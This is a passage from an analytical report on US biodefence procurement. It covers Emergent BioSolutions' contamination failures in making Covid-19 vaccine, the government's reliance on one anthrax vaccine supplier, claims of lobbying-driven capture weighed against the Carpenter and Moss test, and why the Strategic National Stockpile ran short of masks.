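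The government turned to the plant in spring 2020, soon after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a memo by House staff, describes the terms. On 24 May HHS awarded Emergent $628 million, of which $542 million reserved space at Bayview and two other Maryland sites until the end of 2021, at about $27 million a month. The government had to pay this fee whether or not it used the space. If it did use the space, the fee counted toward the cost of manufacturing, but it couldn't carry unused capacity over to a later month.

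A reservation fee can make sense, because a company that keeps a production line free for the government may have to turn away other customers, who would pay well in a pandemic. But Emergent's chief financial officer told investors in July 2020 that the reservation itself involved "minimal costs", and the company named the fees among the main reasons for its higher profit margins.

The government had ample warning about the plant. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), the final staff report of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, shows that BARDA assessed Bayview on 1 April 2020, less than eight weeks before the award. BARDA found "substantial evidence" that the site was breaking the FDA's manufacturing rules, with inadequate oversight of quality and a "failure of quality systems". The FDA inspected the plant the same month and found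 untrained employees and poor separation between areas where products might mix. In June, the FDA told Emergent that the plant was not ready for commercial production.

Officials recommended Emergent anyway to Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, which in July signed contracts worth $482 million and $174 million for Emergent to make their vaccines at Bayview. Later that month HHS agreed to pay another $30 million for extra space, an amount it later cut to $20 million. When ASPR, then headed by a former Emergent consultant, sought priority status for the contract in August, it explained that it had determined Emergent had "the required experience and available capacity" to make vaccine components at commercial scale in time.

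Bayview had manufacturing capacity that the government had spent eight years paying for. With people dying and every vaccine maker looking for factory space, that was a strong argument for using the plant and trying to fix its faults along the way. But the plant's manufacturing experience was limited. In June 2020 the government's manufacturing adviser, Carlo de Notaristefani, reported that it had concentrated on research and development for more than eight years, and he rated both staffing and compliance as significant risks. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, later told House staff, "Shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's manufacturing experience would carry over.

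### What the plant produced

Contamination began within months. In October and November 2020 Emergent lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbial contamination, and an AstraZeneca team concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In February 2021, according to an outside consultant's email, employees took warning tags off two containers about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, then put them back that evening. On 5 March Johnson & Johnson found that a batch of its vaccine contained traces of AstraZeneca's. Emergent told HHS three weeks later. In April the government stopped production of both vaccines, and production of Johnson & Johnson's resumed in August.

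The staff report gives these totals, in millions of doses:

| Period of production | Destroyed for quality failures | Expired in quarantine | Released by the FDA | Awaiting completion or tests in May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2021 halt | 240 | 60 | 180 | 0 |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 135 |

About 390 million of some 705 million doses were therefore lost or due for destruction. The figures are approximate because they include batches that Emergent abandoned partway through and because the number of doses in a batch varies. The 60 million doses that expired in quarantine were not necessarily contaminated. The FDA released more than 180 million doses after testing showed they were safe, which is a substantial contribution but only about a quarter of what the plant started to make.

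Emergent attributed the failures mainly to the speed of the work. It told the FDA in April 2021 that a "sudden scale-up" to full production of two vaccines had strained its equipment and storage, and that the plant was running at full capacity for the first time. It promised better training and independent testing of every new batch. Its chief executive apologised at a House hearing that May.

This explanation accounts for only some of the trouble. In June 2020, before commercial production began, Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote that he had warned senior colleagues about the company's quality systems "for a few years". Production resumed in August 2021 after a four-month pause to fix the plant. The plant then had only one vaccine to make, but six of the next 15 batches still failed. The staff report is the work of one party's investigators, who were critical of the previous administration,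 but these points come from the company's own emails and from batch records.

HHS ended the contract on 1 November 2021. By then it had paid Emergent about $330 million, and by ending the contract it avoided paying about $320 million more. BARDA's director told House staff that HHS could have ended the contract for default, but instead agreed with Emergent to end it for the government's convenience, to avoid a long and expensive legal fight. HHS didn't ask for its earlier payments back, because the FDA had released some of the doses.

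Agencies usually punish a contractor that fails this badly by giving future business to another company. HHS could not do this for anthrax vaccine because Emergent was the only supplier, which weakened its bargaining position. The staff report does not show, however, that HHS was lenient because it needed Emergent's other products.

### Emergent in 2025 and 2026

The FDA approved a newer anthrax vaccine, Cyfendus, in July 2023. It takes two doses, which meets the goal that led HHS to contract with VaxGen two decades earlier. Doctors have already used it after people inhaled anthrax in Wyoming, as CIDRAP's *Cyfendus for postexposure prophylaxis after inhalation anthrax exposures in Wyoming* reports. But Emergent BioSolutions makes both Cyfendus and BioThrax, with the same active ingredient, so the United States still depends on one supplier.

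HHS ordered $30 million of Cyfendus in September 2025. Emergent BioSolutions' *Form 8-K* (2026) records a further $24 million order in August 2026. The Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, ordered $20 million of BioThrax in 2025 and up to $21.5 million for 2026, with options for two more years.

Emergent also supplies much of the defence against smallpox. In 2025 it won orders of $56 million for the smallpox vaccine ACAM2000 and $51.9 million for CNJ-016, an antibody treatment for complications of smallpox vaccination. The government renewed both in 2026, with an order of about $54 million for CNJ-016 in March (Baker, 2026, *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts*) and one of $52.7 million for ACAM2000, which Emergent announced in June (Emergent BioSolutions, 2026).

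The anthrax orders are far smaller than they used to be. The 2011 contract allowed for $250 million a year, about five times what the two departments together ordered in 2025. So a sole supplier can't force the government to keep buying at the old rate, although HHS can't buy the same protection from anyone else. In a May 2026 filing, Emergent BioSolutions listed the availability of US government funding first among its risks.

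The Cyfendus contract includes two modest safeguards. It ties the price to the age of the doses and sets a maximum age, so Emergent can't deliver vaccine that is about to expire. It also calls for a backup company to fill the vials, which would help if the usual filling line broke down, but Emergent would still have to make the vaccine.

### What a second supplier would cost

Developing a rival vaccine from scratch can take 15 years, according to GAO, and cost at least $500 million. A newcomer that won half of the roughly $50 million a year the government now spends on anthrax vaccine would need 20 years to recover that $500 million, even if its doses cost nothing to make. Companies would therefore have little reason to develop one without a subsidy.

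The government wouldn't recover the money through lower prices either. If competition cut prices by a third, the government would save about $17 million a year, and it would take about 30 years to recover a $500 million subsidy. The better argument for a second supplier is that one company's production can stop without warning. Bayview stopped production for almost four months during the pandemic, though other factories were still making Covid-19 vaccines. If Emergent's anthrax vaccine production stopped for that long after an attack, the country would have only the doses already stockpiled.

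A cheaper option would be to pay a second company to make Emergent's existing vaccine. BARDA gave Emergent, the sole supplier, a contract of up to $107 million to expand production at Lansing. That contract gives a rough idea of the minimum cost of adding a second manufacturer, since it covered proving to the FDA that vaccine from a new, larger process was equivalent to the old. The second company would also have to equip a plant and learn the process from Emergent, which would have little reason to train a competitor.

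A second supplier is possible, as the government's smallpox vaccine purchases show. HHS ordered a vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic through BioShield in June 2007, and the government has also kept buying ACAM2000 from Emergent. Bavarian Nordic's vaccine has other customers because it also protects against mpox, a related disease that spreads naturally, whereas anthrax vaccine has no comparable market. EconoTimes' *Bavarian Nordic Says UK Awarded It Four-Year Vaccine Supply Deal* reports that Britain signed a new contract for the Bavarian Nordic vaccine in November 2026.

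### What made the dependence possible

Entering the market cost a lot compared with the sales on offer, and FDA licensing made entry harder still. A licence applies to a particular vaccine made by a particular process, so when HHS was unhappy with Emergent, it couldn't hand the work to another drug company. Old doses kept expiring and the alternative was years away, so at any given moment it made sense to buy more BioThrax. A second supplier would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars up front, and the money would have seemed wasted for as long as Emergent delivered.

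The main problem at Bayview was that HHS paid for readiness without making Emergent demonstrate it. The plant could have made a few full-size batches every year and thrown them away if nobody needed them. That would have been expensive and looked wasteful in a quiet year. But it would probably have exposed the poor cleaning and lack of trained staff before 2020, while there was still time to fix them or find another factory.

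## Industry influence on what the stockpile bought

HHS kept buying anthrax vaccine from Emergent because no other company could supply it. The lack of another supplier doesn't explain how much HHS bought, or why the vaccine took up so much of a budget that also had to cover pandemics and chemical attacks. Critics blame Emergent's influence in Washington. If they are right, HHS was captured as well as dependent, and a second supplier alone would not have solved the problem.

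### The New York Times investigation

The best-known version of the charge appeared in March 2021 in a New York Times investigation, *How One Firm Put an "Extraordinary Burden" on the U.S.'s Troubled Stockpile*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*, the reporters used more than 40,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 60 people who knew the stockpile. They found that over the previous decade, nearly half of the stockpile's budget of about half a billion dollars a year had gone to Emergent's anthrax vaccine. This left less money for masks and other supplies that the country needed when Covid-19 arrived.

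Officials are supposed to choose purchases based on how best to save American lives, but the Times concluded that the financial interests of a few biotechnology companies, including Emergent, had largely driven the choices. The White House responded by announcing an audit of the stockpile. It also called off a meeting at Emergent's Baltimore plant (Buntz, 2021, *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit*).

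The contract values make the budget share plausible. The 2011 contract allowed for up to $250 million a year, half of the $500 million budget. BioCentury's *Emergent BioSolutions, HHS infectious news* reports that a later CDC contract was worth $911 million. If it also ran for five years, it came to about $182 million a year, or 36% of the budget. A separate two-year BARDA contract for $100 million would bring the total to 46%, though BARDA may have paid for it from a different fund.

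Spending a large share of the budget on anthrax is not necessarily a mistake. Half would be far too much if anthrax were one of twenty equal dangers, but might be too little if an attack were likely. The charge of industry influence therefore depends on how the government decided on this spending.

### Lobbying and the campaign against VaxGen

Emergent's executives saw VaxGen's 2004 contract as a threat to their company's existence. A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised by CIDRAP News in December 2007, found that Emergent nearly tripled its spending on lobbyists in 2004 and paid 52 lobbyists a total of $5.29 million between then and June 2007. VaxGen spent $720,000 on six lobbyists, according to *Anthrax vaccine*, a critical Scientific American blog post by the physician Judy Stone. Emergent kept lobbying after its rival had gone, spending more than $3.2 million in 2011 alone. The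 New York Times, as quoted in Law Street Media's *Emergent Biosolutions, Insider Trading, and the Gemba Shuffle*, listed "well-connected lobbyists and campaign contributions" among the company's standard tools.

These sums show how much Emergent had at stake, but not whether its lobbying worked. HHS's three orders for BioThrax between 2005 and 2007 were worth at least $643 million. If lobbying raised the chance of winning them by one percentage point, it added about $6.4 million in expected sales, which is more than it cost, so a sensible company would have paid for it even if it nearly always failed.

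The lobbyists' arguments are more informative. They told officials and legislators that civilians had no vaccine stockpile, that Emergent was ready to fill one, and that VaxGen had not proved it could deliver. These arguments were reasonable, and VaxGen did later fail to deliver. The lobbyists also warned that Emergent might stop making BioThrax if the government didn't buy some for civilians. This warning used Emergent's bargaining power as the sole supplier, and it could sway an official who found the other arguments unconvincing.

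The Los Angeles Times found that Emergent and its allies in Congress had also ridiculed VaxGen and questioned the competence or motives of officials who supported the new vaccine. Representative Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, called for an investigation of VaxGen's contract, according to Government Executive's *Biodefense Showdown* (2006). His district included BioPort, the Emergent subsidiary that made BioThrax. But representatives often defend local employers, and Rogers might have called for one without any lobbying.

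According to the newspaper, the campaign damaged VaxGen's credibility with Congress and the administration, and officials who had once helped the company stopped doing so just as it needed more time. The most specific evidence is about an advance payment that VaxGen requested but never got. Noreen Hynes, who ran the HHS office in charge of BioShield drugs and vaccines, said she had asked for permission to make the payment and officials "at the highest level" had refused. They may have refused because of Emergent's lobbying, but VaxGen's troubled finances could also have been the reason.

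Emergent's spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the lobbying "ultimately served the national interest", because without it the government might have had no anthrax vaccine for civilians. HHS said it had cancelled VaxGen's contract because the company had performed poorly.

In 2008 Emergent bought VaxGen's vaccine technology for $2 million, according to Scientific American, after its developers had spent more than $250 million on it. The purchase gave Emergent control of the product that was supposed to end its monopoly. The purchase doesn't prove that Emergent wanted to suppress the vaccine, and the company later won government contracts to develop one of the same type.

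### Former officials and the description of the threat

The company had recruited well-connected people from the start. When investors bought the Michigan vaccine plant in 1998, they made Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a director and gave him about 10% of the stock. Emergent's later lobbyists included Louis Sullivan, a former head of HHS, and two former policy aides to Vice President Dick Cheney. BioPort also used the law firm McKenna Long & Aldridge to help it win its first BioShield contract. Two of the firm's lawyers had helped Congress with the BioShield law.

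Jerome Hauer, who had been in charge of emergency preparedness at HHS, called a new vaccine "a better long-range option" than expanding production of BioThrax in 2003, while he was still in government. After leaving, he joined BioPort's board, lobbied for the company and, according to Scientific American, radically changed his assessment. His new job is the obvious explanation, but an honest observer could also have changed their mind, because the new vaccine looked promising in 2003 and much less so by 2006.

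Hauer also spoke regularly for the Partnership for Anthrax Vaccination Education, which promoted the vaccine through a website run by a professor at George Washington University. BioPort sponsored the effort, and Hauer's audiences did not learn that the company was paying him. In Congress, the Emergent executive Robert Kramer called anthrax "the No. 1 biologic threat" and complained that HHS was relying on an experimental product to protect the country.

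It is much harder to show that any of this changed what officials believed. The Department of Homeland Security, not HHS or its suppliers, decided which agents were material threats under the BioShield law. Officials also had vivid memories of 2001 and access to intelligence about foreign weapons programmes. They may have come to agree with Emergent about anthrax on their own.

### Robert Kadlec

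Robert Kadlec, who ran ASPR from August 2017 to January 2021, had closer ties to Emergent than any other senior official discussed here. He was a physician and former Air Force colonel who had worked on biodefence in George W. Bush's White House and in the Senate, where he helped draft the law that created ASPR.

Emergent hired Kadlec as a consultant in February 2012. The 2021 memo by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis lists three yearly agreements, at $120,000 each, for advice on international biodefence, which included approaching senior officials in Saudi Arabia. Its summary gives his total pay as at least $360,000. Kadlec told House staff that the work ended in 2014, so he may have received slightly less than the agreed amount. He and Emergent's founder, Fuad El-Hibri, also started a company to sell biodefence advice abroad, with Saudi Arabia as the intended first client.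 Kadlec gave up his share when he returned to the Senate staff in late 2014. When the President nominated him to run ASPR, he did not mention the connection on his Senate questionnaire, according to a Washington Post investigation reported by Business Insider.

During his time in office, Emergent won a $261 million order for its newer anthrax vaccine and a ten-year contract for smallpox vaccine, both in 2019. House staff valued the smallpox contract at $2 billion, while the Post put it at up to $2.8 billion. In 2020 Emergent also won the Covid-19 contract for the Baltimore plant.

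The smallpox contract looks the most suspicious. Emergent bought the rights to the vaccine from its previous supplier four days after Kadlec's nomination, and Kadlec then pushed for the government to stockpile more of it. The price rose from $4.27 to $9.44 a dose, according to Talking Points Memo's *Government Stockpile Secretary Under Scrutiny For Business Ties To Pharma*, so the same money bought less than half as many doses.

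The four-day gap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies usually take months to negotiate a deal like that. The price rise needs more explanation. It could partly reflect higher costs, or an old contract price that had fallen behind costs, and partly the new owner's strong bargaining position. Kadlec's ties are a third possible explanation, but the price alone doesn't favor it over the other two.

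Long contracts can also stay in force after the officials who signed them have left. In March 2026, ASPR ordered more of Emergent's smallpox antibody treatment by using an option in a ten-year contract, as BioPharma Boardroom's *Emergent BioSolutions Secures $54M U.S. Contract and Expands Global Orders* (2026) reports. The contract dates from 2019, according to its number.

Kadlec gave his side in House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (2022). He said that in three and a half years at ASPR he had spoken with El-Hibri or Kramer perhaps five times at most, including one dinner with El-Hibri. He stayed in touch with an Emergent lobbyist, a former colleague from the Bush administration, but described this as mainly social. (In March 2020 the lobbyist had emailed him details about shipping a possible Covid-19 treatment, to "help your discussions".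 Kadlec said he had no solid memory of it.)

Kadlec also denied choosing the Baltimore plant. He said the technical leaders of Operation Warp Speed, the government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, made that decision and his role was to approve the orders. According to an AstraZeneca email from May 2020, he asked the company to start transferring its production process to the plant that month. Kadlec replied that he was reinforcing what Warp Speed had already decided. In 2019, against BARDA's wishes, he had also commissioned a review, which found that Emergent's ability to deliver in a pandemic was largely unproven. This suggests he wasn't doing Emergent's bidding, since he would then have had little reason to commission it.

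The payments and the business partnership establish a conflict of interest that the Senate should have known about, but they don't establish that Kadlec made any decision differently because of it. The Pentagon also buys BioThrax, and by January 2026 the President had nominated Kadlec as an assistant secretary of defense, according to his conference profile, Biotech Showcase's *Robert Kadlec*.

### What it takes to prove capture

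In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. Much writing about capture shows that an industry had a motive to influence an agency and benefited from the outcome, then treats this as proof of capture. Such evidence is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to establish that capture occurred.

Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard for alleging capture. The person making the allegation should offer a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that others could show it to be wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately to cause this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss accept that this test will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are currently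 the bigger problem. The test is for regulation, but it works equally well for purchases.

Carpenter has suggested on ProMarket that we can look for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed. That settles very little here. Congress plainly passed the BioShield law so that the government would buy defences against anthrax, but the law didn't specify what share of the stockpile's budget to spend on them. The critics need a further standard, and the natural one is how many lives each purchase can be expected to save.

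Suppose the government could spend $250 million a year on either anthrax vaccine or masks. If an anthrax attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and the vaccine would save 20,000 lives in an attack, the vaccine saves 200 lives a year on average. If a severe pandemic has a 3% chance each year and the masks would save 10,000 lives in one, the masks save 300, so the government should buy masks. But if the chance of an attack is 2%, the vaccine saves 400 lives a year and the government should buy the vaccine. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of an attack well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

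The number of lives the vaccine would save is also in dispute. The stockpile holds large amounts of ciprofloxacin and doxycycline, antibiotics that treat anthrax, so the vaccine mostly matters where they fail. Kadlec argued in his interview with the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that any serious attacker would try to make the bacteria resistant to both drugs. If he is right, the vaccine is worth a great deal. The critics' view of the public interest is therefore defensible but could still be wrong, which is all this part of the test requires.

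To show that policy moved, the critics need to establish where it started. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials decided in late 2003 to acquire 75 million doses of a new vaccine, which they thought would be enough for simultaneous attacks on New York, Los Angeles and Washington. The decision was bad for Emergent and came before its lobbying surge.

The government never bought BioThrax on that scale. The 2011 contract provided about 9 million doses a year. Because doses had a four-year shelf life, that rate would maintain a stock of about 36 million, less than half of what officials had wanted in 2003. So Emergent did not get the government to hold more anthrax vaccine than officials had originally planned.

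The planned supplier and the source of funding did change. HHS had meant to replace BioThrax with a newer vaccine from another company but ended up relying on BioThrax. The 2003 plan drew on BioShield's special fund, while the later purchases took up much of the annual budget that also had to pay for pandemic supplies. Both changes favoured Emergent. Whether the funding change harmed the public depends on the chance of an attack, which is unknown.

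Emergent's attempts to influence these decisions through spending, hiring and argument are well documented. The company said that its lobbying had made a difference, but how much of a difference is disputed.

The instability of VaxGen's vaccine is a strong alternative explanation for the cancellation. David Michaels, writing on the public health blog The Pump Handle that week, said the failure came as no surprise to some observers and accused VaxGen of selectively mining the data from its failed AIDS vaccine trial. HHS also gave VaxGen more time in May 2006, well into Emergent's campaign, which is hard to reconcile with Emergent controlling the decision, although HHS ordered more BioThrax that month too. The lobbying probably lost VaxGen some goodwill and perhaps a second extension. This is an inference from the timing and from what former officials such as Hynes and Russell said, and it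 does not show that VaxGen would otherwise have succeeded.

### Fear of anthrax as a rival explanation

The budget share also has an innocent explanation. GAO traced the demand for new medical defences to the 2001 attacks. Congress then told officials to prepare, and only one licensed anthrax vaccine existed. Even an official with no ties to Emergent would have bought a lot of BioThrax.

The 2003 plan is good evidence for this explanation. Officials wanted 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine when they expected the money to go to someone other than Emergent, so Emergent's lobbying can't have been the main reason for their interest in anthrax.

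The explanation has two weaknesses, though. First, fear after 2001 explains the early purchases better than those made ten or fifteen years later, when officials had had time to compare anthrax with other dangers and had been through the 2009 influenza pandemic. The need to replace expired doses partly explains the later purchases. Second, the lack of another licensed vaccine was partly what Emergent had been lobbying for. If the campaign helped cause VaxGen's failure, then Emergent's influence helped create the lack of alternatives that was used to justify buying from it.

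The finding that company interests largely drove the budget is therefore the least certain part of the charge. The budget share and the lobbying totals are consistent with it, but they would look much the same if officials had been frightened, legally obliged and short of alternatives. Telling these explanations apart would take stronger evidence, such as a recommendation from the stockpile's own experts to buy less, followed by pressure from the company and a reversal.

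Even if the full charge is true, it would be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which an industry's influence reduces a policy's benefits but the public still gains from it. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or completely replaced the policy. If the charge is true, the government overpaid or bought the wrong mix, but it did get a licensed vaccine that might be badly needed. The right response would be to reduce the company's influence over the purchases rather than end them.

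### Cultural capture

Officials may also be influenced by something between honest fear and purchased loyalty. James Kwak, a legal scholar who contributed a chapter to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls it cultural capture. Officials who deal with an industry for years may pick up its assumptions and vocabulary until they can't easily imagine another approach. This can happen without bribes or threats, and they may not notice it.

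The idea of regulatory capture is older than the term. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. The older such a body gets, he wrote, the more inclined it will be "to take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof that the railways captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that Olney expected them to.

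Conditions in American biodefence favoured industry influence. The field was small, the same people moved between the White House, Congress, HHS and the suppliers, and Emergent was by far the largest seller of anthrax vaccine. In 2021 Emergent's board praised El-Hibri for "leveraging his critical relationships with key customers, Congress, and other stakeholders", according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

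Cultural capture is very hard to tell apart from sincere agreement. Kadlec had worked on biodefence in the White House years before Emergent paid him. The company may have hired him because he already took biological attack seriously, in which case the payments did not cause his views. Carpenter and Moss therefore apply the same three-part test to cultural capture as to other kinds. A shared outlook counts only if it harms the public and companies deliberately worked to create it. BioPort's undisclosed sponsorship of talks about anthrax is evidence of such an effort, but it does not show that the effort persuaded the officials who set the budget.

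One way to test whether Emergent influenced officials would be to compare those who had dealt with the company for years with similar officials who had not, such as specialists in pandemic influenza or hospital supply, and ask each group to divide the same budget. If both gave nearly half of it to anthrax vaccine, the company's influence would be an unlikely explanation. If only the first group did, the difference could still be due to selection, since people who worry about anthrax are more likely to take jobs buying anthrax vaccine. To account for this, the comparison would have to follow the same officials before and after they started working with the company.

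## Neglect of the Strategic National Stockpile between emergencies

When Covid-19 reached the United States in early 2020, the stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Emergent's critics blame the money spent on anthrax vaccine, which is part of the explanation, but officials had also chosen during a decade of tight budgets to leave masks to the commercial market. The stockpile's legal purpose never changed, so the shortage is mainly a case of erosion.

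### How officials decide what to hold

The law largely lets the Secretary of HHS decide what the stockpile contains. The Secretary must keep the supplies that are "appropriate and practicable" for a bioterrorist attack "or other public health emergency", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023). GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) describes how officials should turn this requirement into a list of purchases.

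The Department of Homeland Security first decides which agents threaten the country, and HHS assesses how each could affect public health. Experts then set a target quantity for each type of product. As a hypothetical example, if 500,000 people inhaled anthrax and each needed antibiotics for 60 days, the target would be 30 million daily doses.

Each year an interagency group, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, compares the stockpile's targets with what it holds. Its members include ASPR, CDC, the FDA and the Defense Department. Under procedures from 2014, the group's experts ranked products by how critical they were, how many threats they worked against, how well they worked, and how easy they were to maintain and use. These rankings fed into an annual review that recommended purchases. Stockpile staff turned the review into a spending plan, senior HHS officials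 decided what to cut, the President asked Congress for money, and Congress voted on the request. The process took about three years. The 2016 review, based on the stock held in March 2016, guided purchases for the 2019 fiscal year.

By 2020 the stockpile had problems at nearly every step. Threat planning had concentrated on deliberate attacks and influenza, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023). Planners expected to recognise influenza patients by their symptoms, so they saw no need to stock tests. This left the stockpile without swabs or other testing supplies for the coronavirus, which people without symptoms can spread.

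In July 2021, the stockpile was also below the 2016 review's targets for most products, according to GAO. (HHS keeps the exact quantities secret.) One ASPR official told GAO that meeting every target would cost billions of dollars a year more than the stockpile's budget, but ASPR had never estimated the full cost.

The annual review then stopped. In 2017 ASPR began to reorganise the interagency group because its head thought decisions by consensus took too long. The group did not meet from 2018 to 2020, and ASPR skipped the reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019, although the law required them. Officials told GAO that nobody at ASPR was responsible for making sure the reviews happened. Staff kept buying supplies based on an old review and instructions from the head of ASPR.

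The reviews resumed in 2020, but with little input from outside ASPR. They listed every gap without ranking them by priority, on the assumption that money and manufacturing capacity were unlimited. ASPR raised the targets for three types of product in 2020 and changed them back in 2021. CDC officials told GAO that these changes had no clear rationale.

While CDC ran the stockpile, Congress voted on budget requests that left out much of what the experts had recommended, even when the reviews were on time. This was because officials felt unable to ask for more money without cutting other CDC programmes.

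### Why nobody replaced the masks

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the stockpile sent out 85.1 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that block most airborne particles. This was part of the largest deployment in its history, according to the National Academies' *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2016), a chapter in a workshop summary. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reports that emergency funds from 2007 and 2009 had paid for this equipment. In mid-2009 the trade group for mask manufacturers called for "immediate action" to restock. An association of state health officials made the same recommendation in a federally funded report in 2010.

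The stockpile had a regular budget of about $600 million a year, and officials gave priority to drugs and equipment they could not buy quickly in an emergency. Greg Burel, a former director of the stockpile, told the Senate in 2020 that an interagency group had advised against buying protective equipment unless the budget grew, because such equipment was normally available commercially. GAO found that HHS made no purchases of $1 million or more of protective equipment for the stockpile from fiscal year 2015 through fiscal year 2019.

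In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s, 5 million expired ones and 30 million surgical masks. The estimated need in a severe pandemic was 3.5 billion masks. Kadlec told a Senate committee that there were 35 million N95s, and health officials corrected him. By 24 March staff had shipped about 90% of the stockpile's pandemic supplies. Some hospitals resorted to buying protective equipment from paint shops and beauty salons.

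Leaving masks to the market was a defensible policy, because hospitals can usually order masks from a supplier but may be unable to get botulism antitoxin anywhere except the stockpile. After a hurricane, suppliers elsewhere in the country can make up a local shortage of masks. But in a pandemic, hospitals all over the world need masks at once, so the market can't supply enough of them when the stockpile is relying on it to.

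Government reports on the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak had warned officials that the United States needed factories that could make enough protective equipment. In August 2019 HHS led Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic. It showed that manufacturers would be unable to meet demand and that other countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. ASPR issued its report on the exercise in January 2020, the month the United States reported its first cases of Covid-19.

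Replacing the masks would have helped less than the critics suggest. At an assumed price of $1 per N95, replacing all 85 million would have cost $85 million, about 14% of one year's budget. The government would probably have had to buy them twice by 2020, since N95s usually have a shelf life of about five years. It could have afforded this, but the stock would have risen only from about 1% of the estimated need of 3.5 billion masks to less than 4%. Buying all 3.5 billion would have cost nearly six years' budget. The 85 million masks could have protected many health workers in the first weeks, but preventing the shortage would have required either a far larger stock or factories that could increase production quickly.

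### The move to ASPR

In October 2018, HHS moved the stockpile from CDC to ASPR. Senior stockpile officials told GAO that the move was meant to bring it closer to BARDA and the rest of HHS's emergency response.

The transfer was badly planned. When the inspector general's auditors asked for an integration plan, ASPR staff said they had never seen one. During the pandemic, stockpile staff had to explain to ASPR how they allocated supplies and switch between the two agencies' computer systems. In March 2020 the White House also put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of the Covid-19 response, which disrupted communication with the states.

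But the senior officials generally thought the move was an improvement. They told GAO that they had better access to their leaders and more support for their budget, which rose slightly after the move. The move probably slowed the response to Covid-19, but it can't have caused the mask shortage, which began under CDC nine years before the move.

### Why neglect pays politically

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns to test whether American voters reward politicians for preparing for disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

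By that estimate, a president who spends $10 million preparing an area for floods will prevent $150 million of damage but gain no votes, while spending the same amount on relief after a flood does win votes. A president who cared only about winning elections would therefore spend the money on relief instead of preparation.

The $15 estimate covers natural disasters such as floods and storms, so it doesn't measure the value of a dollar spent on masks. The study also doesn't prove that voters don't reward preparedness at all. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) puts preparedness at only 3% of federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2010, and the effect of such small sums on votes would be hard to detect.

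Route Fifty also describes a later study, in the journal *Political Behavior*, which found that people oppose spending on preparedness because they lack information or have misconceptions about its advantages over relief. If so, voters may be less short-sighted than Healy and Malhotra's title suggests, and a politician who explained the benefits might win some support. But the study also found that a lack of personal experience with disasters did not explain their opposition, so living through Covid-19 may do little by itself to make voters demand a full stockpile.

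The stockpile's funding fits Healy and Malhotra's findings. Congress provided extra money after the 2009 pandemic began and again during the Ebola outbreak in 2014. By February 2022, HHS planned to spend $13.9 billion of Covid-19 relief money on the stockpile, about 23 years of its earlier regular budget. Some of this pattern is sensible, because supplies are needed most during an emergency. But emergency money buys supplies once and does not cover replacing them when they expire. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, told Congress in May 2020 that such funds were only a temporary fix and that the regular budget had to increase.

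### Money, management or biodefence products

Congress gave the stockpile too little money to meet its targets. A budget document for the 2022 fiscal year estimated that the stockpile needed $1.8 billion to maintain its stock and take over products that BARDA had developed, but Congress provided $845 million. In most years since 2009, however, Congress had given at least as much as the President requested. ASPR officials admitted to GAO that the requests had not always reflected the stockpile's needs, because it competed for money with the rest of HHS and the President's other priorities. The administration therefore shares the blame with Congress, which could have provided more than the President requested.

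Poor management is a weaker explanation for the mask shortage. The HHS Office of Inspector General argues that the missing reviews left the stockpile without the information to buy the right supplies before the pandemic. This is doubtful for masks because, on GAO's timetable, the 2017 review would have guided purchases for fiscal year 2020, which began in October 2019, only about three months before the first American cases. The group had also completed its reviews every year up to 2016, and officials had still not restocked the masks.

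There is also little evidence that poor warehousing was to blame, since staff shipped what they had fairly quickly. The HHS Office of Inspector General's later audit of one warehouse, *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security Over Stockpile Site A*, found some inventory discrepancies but adequate physical security.

The spending figures give more support to the idea that the money went to biodefence products. From the 2015 to the 2021 fiscal year, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile, excluding Covid-19 relief money. About three-quarters of it went to anthrax and smallpox products, and only $6 million, or 0.1%, to protective equipment. Four anthrax and smallpox products from one manufacturer accounted for $1.7 billion. GAO doesn't name the company, but the description fits Emergent. The 2016 review had prioritised these four products to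 keep them in production, so dependence on a supplier was helping to erode other parts of the stockpile.

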